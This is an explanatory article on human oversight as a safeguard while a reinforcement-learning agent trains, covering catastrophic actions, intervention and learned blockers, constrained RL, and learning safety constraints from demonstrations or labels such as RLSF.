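# Human intervention as a safeguard while a reinforcement-learning agent trains, when safety can be neither written down nor demonstrated

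## What is human intervention in reinforcement learning, and when is it needed?

Human intervention in reinforcement learning is a safety measure for programs that learn by trial and error. A person, called the overseer, watches the program while it trains and stops or changes any action that looks dangerous, much as a licensed driver sits beside a learner, ready to take the wheel. Engineers use this measure on self-driving cars and robot arms, and much of the research on it has used video games, where mistakes do no harm.

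### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), singles out two features of the approach: this trial-and-error search, and the fact that an action may affect rewards that arrive much later.

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car to follow a lane. At each moment, a reinforcement-learning agent receives a state, which describes the present situation. The car's state was the picture from one camera plus its speed and steering angle. The agent then picks an action, which for the car was a steering angle and a target speed. The environment (the road and the car's own mechanics) moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number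 that measures how well it is doing. The car's reward grew with the distance it covered before the safety driver took control. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that it picks action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

Researchers usually write all this as a Markov decision process, a tuple M = (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of possible states.
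- A is the set of possible actions.
- T is the transition function: T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now. The agent usually starts without knowing T or R and learns about them only from the states and rewards that follow its actions.

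### Why the agent must normally do harm before it avoids it

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple grid world in which the agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching a goal and −200 for stepping into lava. The penalty is part of the reward function from the start, but it doesn't affect the policy until the agent has stepped into the lava. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent without prior knowledge learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it, or a similar one, and being penalized.

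This claim is weaker for model-based agents than for model-free ones. A model-free agent estimates directly how much reward each action will bring, without learning how the world works. A model-based agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the state that follows from a given state and action, and uses the predictions to choose actions. It may therefore foresee a harm it has never caused. Saunders and colleagues compare it to chemists, who avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. But as Kendall and colleagues note, a model-based agent can only be as good as its model, and a model fitted to uneventful driving has no data on crashes. The dynamics model also predicts only what will happen, so somebody still has to tell the agent which outcomes are unacceptable.

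A cleverer way of exploring cannot get round this without outside help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward, and the agent has no experience that would help it tell them apart. Most of learning theory avoids this dilemma by assuming that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone periodically resets the agent. That assumption suits a board game but not a car, since no amount of good driving afterwards undoes a crash.

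In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give each step a probability of passing without catastrophe, so the chance of getting through the whole run is the product of those probabilities. At 99.99 percent per step, an agent has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 steps and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 100,000. The agent in their model may ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm must either keep asking at a rate that never fades or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk over the mentor's goes to zero.

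In their survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) also conclude, on practical grounds, that methods that use no outside knowledge can make disasters rarer but cannot rule them out. A simulator is one source of such knowledge, since the agent can crash there without causing harm. Saunders and colleagues doubt that simulators will suffice for tasks that involve people, where safety matters most, because nobody can simulate people accurately for many of these tasks. Human intervention is most useful when even one failure is unacceptable and no simulator is good enough for the agent to make its mistakes there first.

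### What counts as a catastrophe

An agent in training does most things badly, and if an overseer stopped every clumsy action, the agent would have little to learn from. The overseer therefore needs a threshold for intervening. Saunders and colleagues define catastrophic actions as those that the overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, an overseer would let a car drive too slowly while it learns, but hitting a pedestrian would be a catastrophe even in the car's first hour on the road.

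This definition deliberately contains no formula, so the overseer specifies the class of catastrophes by deciding what to block. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead use the word for any irreparable harm, which makes catastrophe a fact about the world. The overseer's version is more flexible but easier to trivialise. Losing an Atari game harms no one, so Saunders and colleagues stipulated some catastrophes for their experiments, such as letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen in Pong. Such an experiment can show whether a method enforces a human verdict, but not whether the verdict was good.

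The overseer's considered judgment determines what counts as a catastrophe. A tired or slow overseer may let through an action that they would condemn on reflection. If a collision follows, it is still a catastrophe, and the overseer's failure to block the action counts as a miss.

### Catastrophes that the last action can and cannot avert

How early the overseer has to act depends on the physics of the task. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car heading for an obstacle. If the car is moving very slowly, it can brake at the last second, but if it has a lot of momentum, someone has to recognise the danger well before the impact. By a rough calculation, a car braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 14 centimetres from 5 km/h, but needs about 14 metres and two seconds from 50 km/h. For a controller that picks ten actions a second, the stop from 50 km/h takes about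 twenty actions.

Saunders and colleagues call the slow car's collision locally avoidable, because changing course just before it happens is enough to prevent it. The fast car's collision is non-local, because by the last moment every available action leads to the same crash. Even when the obstacle and the damage are identical, the two cases require different skill from the overseer. To prevent a locally avoidable catastrophe, a person only has to see that something bad is about to happen and know one action that averts it, while preventing a non-local one requires prediction. Real driving involves both kinds, but Saunders and colleagues restricted their experiments to locally avoidable catastrophes, and remark that their overseers therefore needed no skill at the games.

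### Three forms of intervention

The literature tends to use "intervention" for all the different ways an overseer can step in. The differences matter here because each way requires the human to have a different ability.

**Stopping the episode.** Training usually runs in episodes, separate attempts that each begin from a starting position. The overseer has to recognise when an attempt has failed and needs a safe way to end it. For a slow robot arm, stopping the motion may be enough, but in a moving car the overseer has to take over the driving quickly. Kendall and colleagues trained an agent to drive a car on a 250-metre stretch of road. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took control, which ended the episode, and the car went back to the centre of the lane for another try. Some kinds of random variation in the steering are easier to anticipate than others,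 so they had to trade off the variation's usefulness against the driver's comfort. They also built in an "undo" command because the driver sometimes stopped for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes, such as to let another driver use the road.

The human can **block or replace a single action** and let the episode continue. In the lava world of Abel and colleagues, when the agent tries to move into the pit, the human withholds the move from the environment, and the agent stays on its square and receives a large negative reward. In the version of Saunders and colleagues, the human sees the state s and the proposed action a. If the pair is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action a* to the environment instead and replaces the reward with a penalty r*. In Pong the replacement action was always "up". This form requires constant attention and a judgement before each action takes effect,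 so the environment has to run slowly enough for a person to keep up. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down for this reason, and they concede that the method can't be used for tasks that are fast by nature.

**The human can take over control for a while**, steering the agent through a difficult stretch and then handing control back. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train robot arms to assemble computer parts and furniture. An operator with a hand controller could take control of the arm at any step, and did so less often as the policy improved. The trained policies succeeded in every test trial, while policies that only imitated humans succeeded in about 50 percent on average. But the operator has to be able to do the task. The system also starts from 20 to 30 recorded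 demonstrations, and each takeover adds a partial demonstration to the data. For one task, whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower, Luo and colleagues judged live correction impractical and relied on 30 demonstrations instead.

Takeover is still common in robot learning in 2026, though often for reasons other than safety. In the training system for dexterous robot hands described in *Res-HIL* (2026), a human may take over when the robot's actions are unsafe or unproductive. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three situations in which operators of the system built by Luo and colleagues have to step in: the arm dithers around one spot, a wrong value estimate keeps driving it away from the object, or it is exploring near obstacles that it may hit or get stuck on. Only the last concerns safety. A good result for takeover is therefore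 weak evidence that it prevents catastrophes, since much of the benefit may come from showing the robot how to do the task.

### When a person can judge but cannot explain or demonstrate

All three forms look workable when the overseer resembles a driving instructor, who can both see trouble coming and drive. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder situation in an appendix. The safety constraints are subjective and hard to state explicitly, there are no demonstrations, not even mediocre ones, and "humans can only judge whether the current state is safe or not". The paper's example is an overseer who brakes because a crash feels close, without calculating the vehicle's motion.

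These conditions rule out takeover, because a person who can steer the agent through the task can also demonstrate it. They also rule out the mentor used by Plaut and colleagues, who answers with an action, so their guarantee does not carry over as it stands. Stopping and blocking can both work with a yes-or-no verdict, provided that something other than the human's skill supplies the safe stop or the replacement action. Even then, a verdict on the current state gives no warning of a non-local catastrophe, as with the fast car, whose position looks harmless until it is too late to save it.

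Xu and colleagues conclude that when safety can be neither written down nor demonstrated, a human in the loop seems to be the only way to guarantee it during training. They are right to hedge, because the theoretical results show that an agent needs some kind of outside knowledge, but not that a person must watch every step. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out that the guarantee holds only if the human always supplies the right action, and that the labour becomes prohibitive in complex environments.

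The remedy is to train a classifier on the overseer's decisions. Saunders and colleagues proposed this scheme in July 2017, building on work by Abel and colleagues from that January, and called it HIRL, for "human intervention reinforcement learning". A person watches the agent from its first action and blocks whatever looks catastrophic. Each decision labels an action in a given state as acceptable or unacceptable. A classifier called the Blocker learns from those labels to imitate the overseer, then takes over for the rest of training. In November 2021 Xu and colleagues extended the scheme to catastrophes that must be averted more than one action ahead. Their agent also learns a dynamics model, which it uses to simulate the next several steps before it acts, and the Blocker checks the simulated states. If the Blocker flags one as catastrophic, a planner replaces the action while there is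 still time to change course. The human never has to predict anything, and in their experiments only the obstacle itself was labelled unsafe.

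## Why can the safety rule not simply be written down or demonstrated?

Most work on safe reinforcement learning assumes that somebody has already written the safety rule as a cost function, c(s, a), which gives each state and action a number for how unsafe it is. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a cost function and a limit on total cost, c_max. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, define the expected cost of a policy π, and the set of allowed policies, like this:

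- J_c(π) = E[c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …]
- Π_c = {π : J_c(π) ≤ c_max}

The agent then looks for the policy in Π_c that earns the most reward. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, everything else has a cost of 0, and costs are not discounted. If c_max = 0.01, Π_c includes a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred. Because c_max limits the average cost, it has to be zero to rule out catastrophes.

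Separating cost from reward keeps the reward simple. Chirra and colleagues suggest that the reward for a self-driving car could just be the travel time. But the designer then has to put everything they know about safety into the cost c.

Even a perfect cost function would not make training safe by itself. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a common algorithm in which the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost. After each round, the algorithm raises λ if the policy's cost exceeded the limit, so safety gets more weight only after the agent has been unsafe.

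### What "no aggressive lane change" looks like as a formula

Chirra and colleagues give aggressive lane changes as an example of behaviour that is hard to capture in a cost function. Regulators have nevertheless tried. UN Regulation No 171, available on the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Its limits on lane changes include these:

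- The manoeuvre may add at most 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration to what the bend in the road produces, and the total may not exceed 3.5 m/s².
- Sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 m/s³ when averaged over half a second.
- A vehicle coming up from behind in the new lane must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel away.
- The car must normally indicate for at least three seconds before it starts to move across.

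The braking rule implies a minimum gap. If the car travels at speed v and the vehicle behind is faster by Δv, the gap must be at least v × 1 s + Δv × A + Δv²/(2 × 3 m/s²), where A is the time before the other driver starts to brake. The regulation sets A at 0.4 seconds if the car's sensors have had the other vehicle's full width in view for long enough, and at 1.4 seconds otherwise. For a car at 100 km/h and a vehicle behind at 130 km/h, the gap is about 43 metres in the first case and 51 in the second. When the sensors detect no vehicle, the system must assume that a fast one is at the edge of their range.

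A designer could write at least part of the rule by setting c to 1 whenever the car breaks one of these limits. But the same passage, which covers only one manoeuvre, also requires "sufficient information" about the surroundings and forbids lane changes that cause a "risk of a collision" with a cyclist or pedestrian, without giving a number for either.

### Four reasons the rule is hard to write

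**The list of dangers is open-ended.** Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot asked to make toast or clean the dishes. Its owner would probably not think to tell it not to break the plates, because any human helper would know. A danger that the designer forgets carries no penalty, so the agent treats it as permitted. Similarly, Saunders and colleagues reject hand-coded danger detectors because accidents in complex settings are too diverse to program for one by one.

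**The boundary is vague.** *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined", even though legislators wrote them down long ago. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) translates 111 German traffic rules into logic. Because many terms were vague, it gives two versions of each rule, one to detect definite compliance and one to detect a definite violation. Suppose a 50-metre gap clearly satisfies a rule and a 5-metre gap clearly breaks it. A 20-metre gap may then trigger neither version, but a cost function still has to give it a number.

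Vague safety rules can sometimes still be formalized. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) covers formal versions of several driving rules, including safe following distance and restrictions on overtaking. But someone has to choose the boundary between safe and unsafe, and that choice may not match what people find dangerous.

**People disagree about what is safe.** Chirra and colleagues point out that judgements of safety vary with individual preferences. One driver may find a one-second gap ample while another finds it frightening. Clearer wording would not settle their disagreement, because each can apply their own standard consistently. A human overseer doesn't remove this difficulty, since the agent learns that overseer's standard. How much overseers differ in practice has to be measured.

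**Danger may depend on what happened before.** The function c(s, a) takes only the present state and action. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, object that the state often leaves out something that matters for safety. Under the three-second indicator rule, for example, a car may change lanes after indicating for four seconds but not after half a second, yet a snapshot of the car with its indicator flashing is the same in both cases. A designer can fix this by adding a timer to the state if they know in advance which part of the past matters. Low and Kumar instead train a neural network to summarise the history, using stretches of behaviour labelled for safety.

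This last problem also affects human intervention. A person watching the car remembers when the indicator came on, but Xu and colleagues' Blocker receives only the current state, the action and the next state. If the state doesn't include the timer, the Blocker can't learn the rule, however many correct labels it is given.

### Inferring the rule from safe behaviour

People who cannot state the rule may still follow it, and a program could try to infer it from recordings of what they do. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse constrained reinforcement learning as the task of inferring from experts' demonstrations the implicit constraints they respect.

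The basic clue is a reward that the expert passes up. Imagine a driver who wants to cross a wood quickly but keeps leaving the straight line. If the program knows that speed is the goal, each detour suggests that something on the direct route is off limits. Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the constraint, c.
2. Train a policy π to earn as much reward as it can while respecting c.
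3. Choose a new c that penalises π as heavily as possible relative to the expert's policy π_E, by maximising J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) averaged over the policies trained so far.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Under their assumptions, some constraint found during the loop yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert, and whose excess violation of the true constraint shrinks towards zero as the loop continues. But the loop can also produce a constraint that forbids everything the expert happened not to do. They therefore use experts with different tasks in the same environment, because the same safety rule applies to all of them. For example, plates shouldn't be broken during either serving or washing-up. Their sufficient condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many suitably different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which would be 400 for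 a grid of 100 squares with four moves.

Recent methods try to learn more from each demonstration. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, fit a dynamics model to safe demonstrations, alter the expert's actions slightly, and simulate the results. They keep the simulated runs that earn more reward than the expert did. If the expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows, a run that earns more must break the constraint, so the program can use it as an unsafe example without anyone carrying it out.

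Zhang and colleagues compared this method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. Across five simulated robot tasks, their method produced 35 to 97 percent fewer violations. On one task, with a four-legged robot, the trained policy still broke the constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 82 for ICSDICE. That is a large improvement, but 15 is far too many if each violation is a catastrophe. The method also assumes that the experts are near-optimal and the reward is known.

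*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumptions that the reward is known and that all experts are of one type. The algorithm groups experts by their behaviour and learns each group's preferences, along with the constraints that all groups share. This helps when drivers, for example, want different things but agree on what is dangerous. It doesn't resolve disagreements about what is dangerous.

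### Where demonstrations fall short

The most obvious obstacle to demonstrating safe behaviour is that the human may be unable to do the task. Low and Kumar note that people struggle to demonstrate a task when the system responds in complex and unfamiliar ways, but can spot an unsafe pattern in its behaviour relatively easily. Most people could not fly a helicopter, but many could tell that one was about to hit a building.

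A subtler problem arises when the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. Chirra and colleagues mention robot arms, whose shape may make human movements a poor guide. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a constraint inferred from safe behaviour depends on what the demonstrator's body could do. A careful driver avoids both hitting a tree and entering any position from which hitting it is unavoidable. Because the recordings contain neither, the learner cannot tell them apart. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the learner recovers the whole region from which failure is inevitable for that demonstrator, not just the location of the tree.

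They tested this with two simulated vehicles, one agile and one sluggish, that had to avoid the same round obstacle. From about 200 demonstrations, the program inferred a larger forbidden region for the sluggish vehicle, as the theory predicts. An agile robot that used this region would be needlessly cautious. Transferring a region from an agile vehicle to a sluggish one is easier, because a very agile demonstrator can approach the obstacle closely, so the inferred region is little more than the obstacle itself.

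There is some evidence that constraints transfer between robots. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned constraints from a simulated four-legged robot, and these let a simple point-shaped robot and a version of the four-legged robot with two legs disabled reach expert-level performance. Qadri and colleagues note that experiments commonly use agile systems, for which the region where failure is inevitable is barely larger than the obstacle itself. That may be why transfer worked here, and the result gives little reassurance about less agile systems such as a heavy lorry.

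Demonstrations also fail to show where danger begins, even with the right body and a skilled expert. If every recorded driver stays at least 30 metres behind the car in front, the recordings don't show whether 20 metres is dangerous or just a distance nobody chose. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identifies which policies a program can infer to be safe from safe demonstrations. If two policies both keep their expected cost within the limit, so does a policy that picks one of them at random at the start of each trip. The program can therefore treat all such mixtures of the demonstrated policies as safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any other policy, some constraint exists under which every demonstration was optimal and that policy is unsafe, so the demonstrations cannot certify it without further assumptions.

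A learner must therefore either stay close to the recordings or take risks. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) looks for a compromise. Its algorithm tries to keep the estimated value of an unfamiliar step no higher than that of a similar demonstrated step, so that the agent does not try unfamiliar steps just because they promise a large reward. But the agent also learns from its own interactions with the environment, and nobody stops its dangerous actions during that learning. With safety labels, a person can tell the agent directly that a 20-metre gap is safe, even if no expert ever drove that close.

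### Is a human overseer the only way?

Like Xu and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues see human oversight as the only way to guarantee safety during training, but they add "currently" and allow for an automated overseer that is equally reliable. Spelled out for the case where nobody can state or demonstrate the rule, the argument runs as follows:

1. Even one catastrophe is unacceptable, from the first step of training.
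2. A model-free agent without prior knowledge learns too late what to avoid.
3. Something outside the agent must therefore stop the action before it takes effect.
4. Whatever does this must recognise danger, and nobody can supply a formula or demonstrations to build it from.
5. No other source of safety knowledge is good enough.
6. A person can recognise the danger in time, and a safe replacement action exists.

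The first three steps show only that the agent needs some kind of outside help, so the argument for using a person is no stronger than the case against each alternative.

**Training in simulation** requires a simulator that reproduces the relevant dangers, and lessons that carry over to the real world. Saunders and colleagues have doubts about simulating people, and they think carrying the lessons over reliably would take better methods. Xu and colleagues assume that no harmless practice environment exists, but this assumption is too strong for many physical dangers. A simulator can show a robot arm hitting a table without modeling people, and a person can label the simulated collision as unacceptable before any real arm moves. Saunders and colleagues themselves suggest training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes.

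**Shields** are programs that check each action against a formal rule and let through only what they can prove safe. *SanDRA* (2025) applies this idea to a language model that makes driving decisions. The model may read traffic rules in its instructions in more than one way, so a separate step checks its decisions against the rules in logical form. One rule requires the gap to the car in front to exceed a safe distance calculated from both cars' speeds and the reaction time. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) uses a map and a set of formal traffic rules to derive the free space each vehicle needs.

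Such proofs hold only for the rules and the model of the world they assume, and Low and Kumar object that methods of this kind require detailed knowledge of the safety requirements. A designer therefore can't build a shield for "do nothing that feels aggressive", but can still build one for "do not hit the car in front", which may prevent the worst outcomes. The designer can use the shield for the dangers they can formalise and leave the rest to the overseer.

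An agent might avoid dangerous exploration by starting from a known safe policy, but Saunders and colleagues raise two objections to learning that policy by imitation. The learned policy may differ from the human's at a critical moment, and further reinforcement learning may bring catastrophic behaviour back. In the situation that Xu and colleagues describe, there is also nothing to imitate.

However, a safe policy need not come from a demonstration. An engineer may know that a slow robot arm is safe when it stands still, without being able to show it how to assemble anything. Standing still can then serve as a replacement action, but somebody or something still has to decide when to use it, because an arm that never moves learns nothing. If several safe policies are known, the result of Lindner and colleagues lets an agent choose among mixtures of them without supervision, though it may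 never find a better policy outside those mixtures.

A live overseer is therefore not always necessary. When nobody can write the safety rule down, the standard exists only in people's judgments, but people can make many of those judgments in advance, on simulated crashes or recorded near misses. This works only for situations that somebody thought to include. A learning agent also gets into situations that nobody foresaw, and a person watching live can still judge those.

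## How much can a learner get from a person who only says "safe" or "unsafe"?

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If 99 states out of 100 are safe, a label carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the learner could nearly always have guessed it. A demonstration contains far more, since every step picks one action out of all those available. But most of that information is about how to do the task, so a label can still be useful for learning what is safe, even though it carries less.

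### Labels, demonstrations, rankings and corrections

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes human feedback of many kinds as a choice from a set of options, which tells the learner something about what the person wants. Suppose a learning car follows another at 20 metres, and the person watching thinks this is too close. They could respond in four ways:

- **Demonstration.** The person drives the same road and stays 35 metres behind, which leaves open whether 20 metres is safe.
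- **Ranking.** The person compares the drive with another at 10 metres and prefers the first. The learner finds out that 20 metres is better than 10, but not that both are unacceptable.
- **Corrective action.** The person brakes. The learner finds out that braking was better than what it was doing.
- **Safety label.** The person says "unsafe". The learner finds out that 20 metres is on the wrong side of the line, but not by how much.

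Rankings are one of the best ways to learn what people want in general. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that they can leave less doubt about the reward than demonstrations or corrections, because a ranking can compare any two runs, while demonstrations and corrections only compare runs that begin in the same state. Learning safety, however, also requires a cut-off between safe and unsafe runs. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that judging whether a run satisfies a constraint is equivalent to ranking it against an imaginary run exactly at the limit. A safety label therefore has a fixed reference point, which an ordinary ranking lacks.

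Rankings also mix safety with other qualities, since a person may prefer a drive because it was faster. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), earlier methods for learning constraints from demonstrations or rankings require somebody to separate the task from safety first. Safety labels make this separation because the person judges only whether the behavior was safe. Rankings can also lead a learner to underestimate the constraint, which is worse than overestimating it when even one failure is unacceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by changing the standard statistical model of how people rank.

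*Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) notes that corrective actions take less mental effort than whole demonstrations, especially when the person and the agent sense and move differently. But the person still has to know a better action, which a safety label does not require.

### Before the action or after it

In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, the overseer judges each action before it takes effect, so by labelling an action "unsafe" the overseer both prevents the harm and teaches the learner about it. If the label comes after a crash, it can only help the learner learn. An emergency stop can also come in time to prevent harm. In the version that *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) analyses, the person sees a robot's planned path and picks the point at which it should stop.

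Many methods that learn from safety labels collect them between rounds of training, from recordings of the agent. This is much easier for the person, who can watch a recording at any speed instead of having to keep up with the agent in real time. But the labels come too late to prevent anything dangerous the agent did.

### From one label on a stretch to a verdict on each state

Chirra and colleagues use such labels in an algorithm called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The agent runs its current policy for a while. An evaluator, either a person or a program, then watches some of the runs and labels them in segments of k steps. The algorithm infers a cost function from the labels, uses it to improve the policy, and starts again.

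The evaluator must call a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues considered asking for an overall impression or a judgement based on the number of unsafe states, but expected people to apply those standards less consistently. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the same rule for agents that operate computers.

The algorithm now has to work out which steps made a segment unsafe. Let pₜ be its estimate of the probability that step t, a state and the action taken there, is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the estimate for the whole segment is a product:

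P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

The natural way to fit the estimates is to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This means minimising a loss that sums −log P over the segments labelled safe and −log(1 − P) over those labelled unsafe.

This fails over long segments. Suppose a neural network starts by giving every step a probability of 0.5. Over 1,000 steps, P is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so 1 − P is practically 1 and its logarithm is almost 0. An "unsafe" label then has almost no effect on the network. Even at 0.99 per step, P is only about 0.00004. When Chirra and colleagues tried to minimise this loss directly, the gradients, which determine how training changes the network, quickly vanished or exploded.

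They therefore replace 1 − P, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with the probability that every step is:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

The substitute loss gives each step the label of its segment. This misdescribes unsafe segments, since one bad step is enough to make a segment unsafe. But the logarithm in the loss then splits into a sum with one term per step, which avoids computing a long product inside a logarithm. The substitute loss is also never smaller than the original, so a low value guarantees that the original is low too.

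Suppose that a particular state and action occur d_g times in safe segments and d_b times in unsafe ones. Their part of the loss is −d_g log p − d_b log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives d_g/p = d_b/(1 − p), and therefore:

p = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

The algorithm assigns a state a cost of 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise, which amounts to a majority vote. A safe state seen 30 times in safe segments and 20 times in unsafe ones gets p = 0.6, so the algorithm correctly labels it safe. Another safe state, seen 10 times in safe segments and 15 in unsafe ones, gets p = 0.4, so the algorithm wrongly labels it unsafe. The second state may be a harmless piece of road just before a bend where the car often crashes.

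### Why the errors fall on the cautious side

A truly unsafe state never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment. Its d_g is 0, so p is 0 and the algorithm always labels it unsafe. The only errors are therefore false alarms, and a policy that stays within the limit on inferred cost also stays within the limit on true cost. Shorter segments tend to reduce the false alarms, but only single-step segments are certain to eliminate them.

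This argument assumes that every label is correct and that every state has appeared in the feedback. A few wrong labels do little harm. If the evaluator misses the danger in a fifth of the segments that contain an unsafe state, p rises only to 0.2. The algorithm doesn't treat the state as safe until the evaluator misses the danger at least half the time, so consistently missing the same danger does more harm than occasional carelessness.

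The second assumption matters more during training, because a learning agent keeps reaching new states. For a state without labels, the formula gives 0/0. The network's estimate then depends on how it generalises from other states, and nothing ensures that the estimate errs towards caution.

False alarms also tend to last. Chirra and colleagues note that if the cost function marks a safe region as unsafe, the policy avoids it and never collects the labels that would correct the mistake. RLSF can correct the opposite error, where a dangerous region is marked as safe, but it does so by letting the agent act dangerously there and having the evaluator label what happened.

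### What RLSF achieved

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated benchmark tasks, with six independent training runs for each. Seven tasks allowed no violations and required the robot to stay on the right side of a boundary or below a speed limit. The other four set a limit on collisions with obstacles.

They compared RLSF with two methods that imitate good runs and steer away from bad ones. A good run must be both safe and well rewarded in SIM, but only safe in SDM. Both methods received labels for every run, while RLSF received them only for runs with enough unfamiliar states. The table gives the average percentage of steps that broke the constraint on six of the tasks that allowed no violations.

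| Task | RLSF | SIM | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 1.9 | 35.2 | 11.4 |
| Car Circle | 0.54 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 0.01 | 13.3 | 92.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.06 | 0 | 59.4 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0 | 1.6 |

The zeros came with poor performance. On HalfCheetah, for instance, SIM earned a reward of 257 and RLSF 2,113. On seven of the 11 tasks, RLSF came within about 80 percent of the best run of an agent given the true cost function.

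These results are good for an algorithm that has to infer the constraint, but not good enough for preventing catastrophes. In Point Circle, 1.9 percent means nine or ten violations in an episode of 500 steps. Violations also occur throughout training, because RLSF never blocks an action. In a driving simulator, the untrained policy was so dangerous that almost any long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the algorithm with almost no safe segments for comparison.

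For the driving tasks and the four obstacle tasks, Chirra and colleagues therefore used a separate label for every step. Point Circle needed about 890 labels, one for each run shown, while Point Goal, an obstacle task, needed labels for about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or nearly eight million labels. A script with access to the true cost function produced the labels, so the experiments test the inference under perfect labels. Chirra and colleagues list the lack of human subjects as a limitation.

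The inferred cost function also worked for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned it with a simple robot called Point, then used it to train a four-legged robot called Doggo from scratch, without new labels. On the Circle task, Doggo broke the constraint in 0.18 percent of steps, compared with 0.63 percent when it trained on the true cost, but it earned about a quarter less reward. These figures come from three training runs.

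Labels have an advantage over demonstrations here, because a constraint inferred from demonstrations depends on the demonstrator's body, as Qadri and colleagues showed. The script labelled only the forbidden places, which are the same for both robots. However, Chirra and colleagues left the robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost function to make the transfer possible. A danger that depends on speed, such as following too closely, would not have transferred this way.

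### When the labels are sparse and the limit is unknown

RLSF assumes that the acceptable total cost is known and that each step is safe or unsafe in itself. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) drops both assumptions. In its example, leaving the lane may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole, but not at high speed on a clear road. The evaluator says only whether the run so far has stayed within acceptable bounds. Once a run has failed, it cannot recover, so if the first 20 steps pass and the first 40 fail, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

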